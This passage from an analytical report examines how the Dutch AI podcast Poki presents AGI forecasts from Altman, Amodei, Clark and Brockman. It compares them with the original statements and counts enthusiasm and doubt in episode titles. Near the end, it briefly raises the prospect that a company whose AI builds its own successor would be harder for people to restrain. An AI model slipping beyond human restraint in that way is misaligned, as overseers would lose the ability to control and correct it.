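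People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. In 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks from their own projects and decided at random whether they could use AI for each. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterwards the programmers believed it had made them 20 percent faster. METR's later data suggest that newer tools do speed up such work, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to be cautious when a host reports having saved an afternoon.

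Measuring a model's performance can be inexpensive, as Snijder (2026) shows in *Week 45* with a test of speech recognition. He heads AI at Info Support, a Dutch IT company, and wanted to know whether a new model would transcribe his podcast better than his current one. In the past he would have run an episode through it and trusted his impression. This time he chose a passage of almost five minutes, full of English jargon and company names, and had Claude Code build a page where he corrected the transcript sentence by sentence to get a reliable reference text. He then ran both models on the passage and counted the words each got wrong, left out or added, as a percentage of the words in the reference.

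The old model's error rate was about 6 percent and the new one's was about 20 percent. The new model's developer had reported good results, but on short sentences read aloud. Snijder also noted the limits of his own test. He used one fragment, ran each model once, and made the reference by correcting the old model's transcript, which gave that model a slight advantage. He says the test took hardly any effort. Klöpping and Hage record more than an hour of Dutch every week, full of English product names, and could run the same test on their own episodes.

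## AGI forecasts and the balance between enthusiasm and doubt

Klöpping and Hage have promoted at least three episodes with forecasts of AGI, one from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and two from Anthropic. Each time, the hosts made the forecast sound more definite than the original speaker had. Listeners can try a new tool right away, but they may wait years to learn whether a forecast was right, and until then they depend on the hosts to report it accurately.

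### Altman's "next year"

In S03E11, from November 2024, the hosts reported that Altman expected AI to be smarter than people "next year". He had just been interviewed by Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who asked what he was excited about in 2025 and what was to come. According to the technology news site Futurism, Altman immediately answered "AGI", said he was excited for that, and then announced that he and his husband were having a child. Futurism considered the answer almost flippant but still took it as a forecast for 2025.

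Altman may have meant that, or he may have been looking forward to another year of working on AGI. He gave no probability, and earlier in the conversation he had said building AGI would still take a huge amount of work.

"Smarter than people" also goes further than OpenAI's definition of AGI, a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A machine could meet that definition and still be worse than people at plenty of other things. Altman gave a longer timeline for superintelligence. In an essay that September, he had written that it was possible in "a few thousand days" but might take longer. Two thousand days would end in March 2030, and three thousand at the end of 2032. The hosts made his forecast sound firmer than it was, and so did Y Combinator. Its series *How To Build The Future*, which carried the interview, introduces him as having predicted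 that superintelligence is "just a few thousand days away".

Altman's "next year" forecast did not come true in 2025. That August OpenAI called GPT-5 "a significant step along the path to AGI", which it would have had no reason to say if it had already reached AGI. The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5* found the phrase hard to reconcile with the company's unspectacular arguments for it. The article also raised the question of whether AI had plateaued, and the benchmark results of 2026 show that it had not. In September 2026, eight months after the forecast year ended, OpenAI's president spoke of an "AGI era". If that description is right, Altman was only a little early.

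In the second half of the same title, the hosts reported that the adoption of AI at work was weakening. They may have had in mind a survey that the software company Slack published that month, in which the share of American desk workers using AI rose only from 32 to 33 percent in three months. This is the clearest case of the hosts setting a doubt beside a forecast, and it is relevant because OpenAI's definition of AGI is about paid work. Still, it is weak evidence against Altman's forecast, since offices are slow to adopt even useful tools.

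### Better than people within three years

S03E20, the January 2025 episode about DeepSeek's cheap model, also included a forecast that AI would be better than people within three years. The notes attribute it to Anthropic, and the source was very probably Dario Amodei, who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal* in Davos that week. Amodei said he didn't know whether AI that was "better than almost all humans at almost everything" would arrive by 2027. He said it could plausibly take longer, but he didn't expect it to take much longer.

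Three years fairly summarizes the date Amodei had in mind. But the hosts leave out his admission that he didn't know, and both uses of "almost", which leave room for large exceptions. Amodei himself expected robotics to come later.

His co-founder Jack Clark was more specific at about the same time, in an interview that Willison quoted in his blog post *Politico: 5 Questions for Jack Clark*. Clark expected that by late 2026 or early 2027 AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually, navigate any software interface, reason alone about complex tasks for long periods, and operate drones or robots. Such a detailed forecast is easier to check than a prediction that AI will get "better". GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on research-level mathematics suggests that the intellectual part was roughly right, but it isn't evidence that AI can operate drones or robots.

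The three years run until January 2028, so it is too early to judge the version the hosts gave, but it is at the early end of the range of forecasts. In January 2026 Amodei shared a stage in Davos with Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and knows his own company's research just as well. Hassabis put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at about 50%, while Amodei stood by his earlier dates. The World Economic Forum introduced its recording by saying that AGI could be "just a few years away", which is consistent with both forecasts. Amodei also warned there that something could go wrong if companies raced ahead without guardrails. A listener who hears only his early date misses that he considered it a reason for caution.

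### The "last invention"

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In the title of their 7 May 2026 episode, Klöpping and Hage dated this last invention to 2028 and attributed the date to Anthropic.

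Three days earlier, in *Import AI 455*, an issue of his personal newsletter, Clark (2026) had given a "60%+" chance that AI research and development with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028. He meant a system powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He called the view reluctant and wrote that he felt dwarfed by its implications. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that Clark relied mainly on benchmark trends and gives a second figure, 30 percent by 2027.

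If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, the two figures imply that Clark gave about 30 percent to the years up to 2027, about 30 percent to 2028 itself, and up to 40 percent to later or never. He would therefore have thought the title's claim, "Comes in 2028", more likely false than true.

The hosts also changed the event being forecast. ForkLog's *Anthropic co-founder forecasts 'self-developing AI' by 2028* describes Clark's scenario, in which a model chooses its own research goals and designs the experiments. A system could do all this and still run short of chips or produce a successor only slightly better than itself, which would leave people with a great deal to invent.

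Naming Anthropic instead of Clark is easier to defend. On the day of the episode, the company's new research institute published an agenda reporting "early signs" that AI was speeding up AI development, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the agenda together with Clark's odds. Axios and The Decoder both gave the 60 percent figure within their first few sentences. ForkLog left it out of its headline, and Klöpping and Hage left it out of their title, where "60 percent chance by 2028" would have fitted. They also had more than an hour to mention it on air.

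A month later Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the institute, set out the case at more length in an essay called "When AI builds itself". In the Dutch trade publication Techzine, Erik van Klinken called self-improving AI pure speculation in *De paniekzaaierij van Anthropic over AI is niet wat het lijkt* (2026) ("Anthropic's scaremongering about AI is not what it seems"). He took particular issue with the essay's figure of an eightfold rise since early 2025 in the code each Anthropic employee contributes per quarter. Clark and Favaro concede in the essay that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Van Klinken also listed recent advances that people had built around the models, including the tools that let agents use other software and the technique of giving a model more time to reason.

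Van Klinken is right that more code is not the same as self-improvement. His list of human inventions is less persuasive, because Clark was predicting that this would change, and who made the advances up to 2026 doesn't settle who will make them in 2028. Van Klinken objected much more to the forecast than to the progress behind it. He accepted that newer models were drastically more accurate and that Anthropic's Mythos might outperform any human security researcher.

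### Brockman's "AGI era"

On 3 September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing about GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He had been more guarded a few minutes earlier. According to a report from the news site The New Stack, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". No test could refute a claim to have reached AGI in that sense. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was more or less admitting it.

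Headlines also made this claim sound more certain. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) turns what Brockman had presented as a reasonable feeling into a statement of fact.

Dutch public radio was more careful. NPO Radio 1's *Het tijdperk van "AGI" zou zijn uitgebroken, maar wat is dat "AGI"?* (2026) (roughly, "The era of 'AGI' has supposedly broken out, but what is that 'AGI'?") puts the term in quotation marks and uses the verb *zou*, which Dutch journalists use to mark a claim they have not confirmed. In the item, on the current affairs programme *EenVandaag*, Arnoud Wokke of the technology site Tweakers explained what AGI is and discussed whether its era had begun. In April, Tweakers had published *Bedrijven streven naar 'agi', maar de definitie verzinnen ze zelf* (2026) ("Companies are striving for 'AGI', but they make up the definition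 themselves"), for which it interviewed Vanessa Evers of CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science.

Klöpping and Hage's titles from 2024 and 2026 fall between these approaches. They attribute each forecast to its source but don't use *zou* or a question mark. Their latest title preserved in the podcast directories dates from 28 May 2026, three months before Brockman's claim, so the titles don't show how the hosts handled it.

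The hosts have also made their own forecasts. In S03E16 they looked ahead to 2025, a year that brought the DeepSeek panic and OpenAI's Operator but not AGI. Checking their predictions would require the recording, and would mean leaving out any so general that almost any year would have confirmed them.

### Repeating what interested people say

Max Read, an American technology critic, thinks journalists should stop telling their audiences that AGI is coming. In *Q&A* (2025), an interview with the *Columbia Journalism Review*, he argued that the term has no accepted, measurable definition. He considered it a misconception taken from films that the whole world will wake up one day and agree that AGI is here. He added that reporters who suggest a transformative technology is imminent help its makers raise funds, and that at the time a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board would have let the company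 out of its agreement with Microsoft. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, describes a loop in which trillions of dollars of investment both require such promises and lead to more of them.

Read was criticising columnists at *The New York Times* and elsewhere, and he did not mention Poki. But Klöpping and Hage did what he objects to, and they have a personal interest in doing so, since their April 2025 notes offer lectures on AI by either host. Critics who name the programme mostly have other complaints, such as its length. None of the five listener reviews on Rephonic accuses the hosts of hype, and one reviewer considers the social and economic context they give a big plus.

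One reply to Read is that laboratory leaders know things outsiders don't. Willison tends to ignore grand statements from companies that are raising money and lobbying on policy, but he takes Clark more seriously than most because of Clark's long-running newsletter. That is a good reason to listen to Clark, though it has more to do with years of published work that anyone can read than with his position. Inside knowledge also adds little support to the 2028 forecast, because Clark wrote that he had based it on public information. Outsiders can therefore check his reasoning more easily than the "early signs" that Anthropic reported from its own offices.

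A better reply is that some of what these people said has come true. AI overtook the average person on ARC-AGI-2 in less than a year, and a programme that had dismissed the laboratories' expectations in early 2025 would have served its listeners badly. This supports the direction of the forecasts far more than their dates. The suspicion that these people are only selling a product also doesn't quite fit Anthropic. According to Techzine, the company was calling for a pause in developing frontier models, although warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it.

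The forecasts are therefore news, and Read's complaint is best taken as advice on wording. He suggested dropping the term AGI and describing what the systems do. Clark's forecast can be stated without the term. "Anthropic founder sees 60 percent chance that AI can build its own successor by the end of 2028" is clumsy, but a listener could check it at the end of 2028.

### Counting enthusiasm and doubt

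Poki's titles contain eager words such as "revolution" and "finally", which suggests listeners have been waiting for the product. A few selected words prove little because another reader could select gloomy ones, so a count needs a rule and a fixed set of entries. The directories preserve the hosts' own titles or notes for 3 April 2025, for four consecutive episodes in January and February 2026, and for 7, 21 and 28 May 2026. Pod Engine also has English summaries of two other episodes from April 2025, but one gives both hosts the wrong surname, so that one is no guide to their tone.

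In this report, an entry counts as a capability announcement if it reports a new ability, a release or wider access to a tool. It counts as a timeline claim if it gives a date for AGI or a similar threshold, and as an expression of doubt if it names a limit, a harm or a reason for worry. An entry can have more than one label.

Five of the eight entries announce a capability: those on wearable devices, MoldBot, MoltBook, the rival launches of February 2026 and the improvement in Copilot. Two of these five also express doubt, and the title of the Copilot entry also makes a timeline claim, the 2028 forecast. The other three entries (the 50,000th subscriber, Schaake's visit, and free AI for everyone in the Netherlands) get no label. Schaake is a critic of technology companies, but the labels depend on what a title announces, not on who the guest is.

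Both entries that express doubt also announce something new. One describes MoldBot as frightening as well as fascinating. In the other, on wearables, Klöpping and Hage write that most of the devices are not yet really smart and ask whether wearing AI will make people more dependent or more autonomous. They also write that "the real revolution" has yet to begin, presenting even the devices' current limits as a promise of further progress.

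Eight entries are too few to characterise more than 130 episodes. Titles and notes also serve to attract listeners, and new AI abilities do that more easily than expressions of doubt.

The hosts' choice of guests and subjects is better evidence of doubt. They devoted an episode to sustainability with Duuk Baten, who advises on responsible AI at SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions. Sustainability is closely tied to the progress they report elsewhere, since o3 needed a great deal of extra computing to get its best score on the intelligence test.

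Marietje Schaake, Poki's guest on 21 May 2026, is a former member of the European Parliament and the international policy director of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center. In her book *The Tech Coup*, she argues that technology companies have taken over powers that belong to democratic governments. Three weeks before that appearance, she gave a European view of American AI policy on the legal podcast *Scaling Laws* (Klonick, Frazier and Schaake, 2026).

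Baten's and Schaake's concerns don't require anyone to doubt that AI works, and a host can take both seriously while believing every forecast in the titles. The concerns become more pressing if the laboratories are right about how fast AI is improving. If Clark is right about 2028, a company that no longer needs people to do its research will be harder for its own staff to restrain, and governments will have more reason to try to restrain it. Schaake's visit came two weeks after the episode on the last invention. Doubt about the technology itself is rarer in what the hosts publish, but it appears in the report of weakening adoption at work and in the puzzles that people could still solve better than the models of March 2025.
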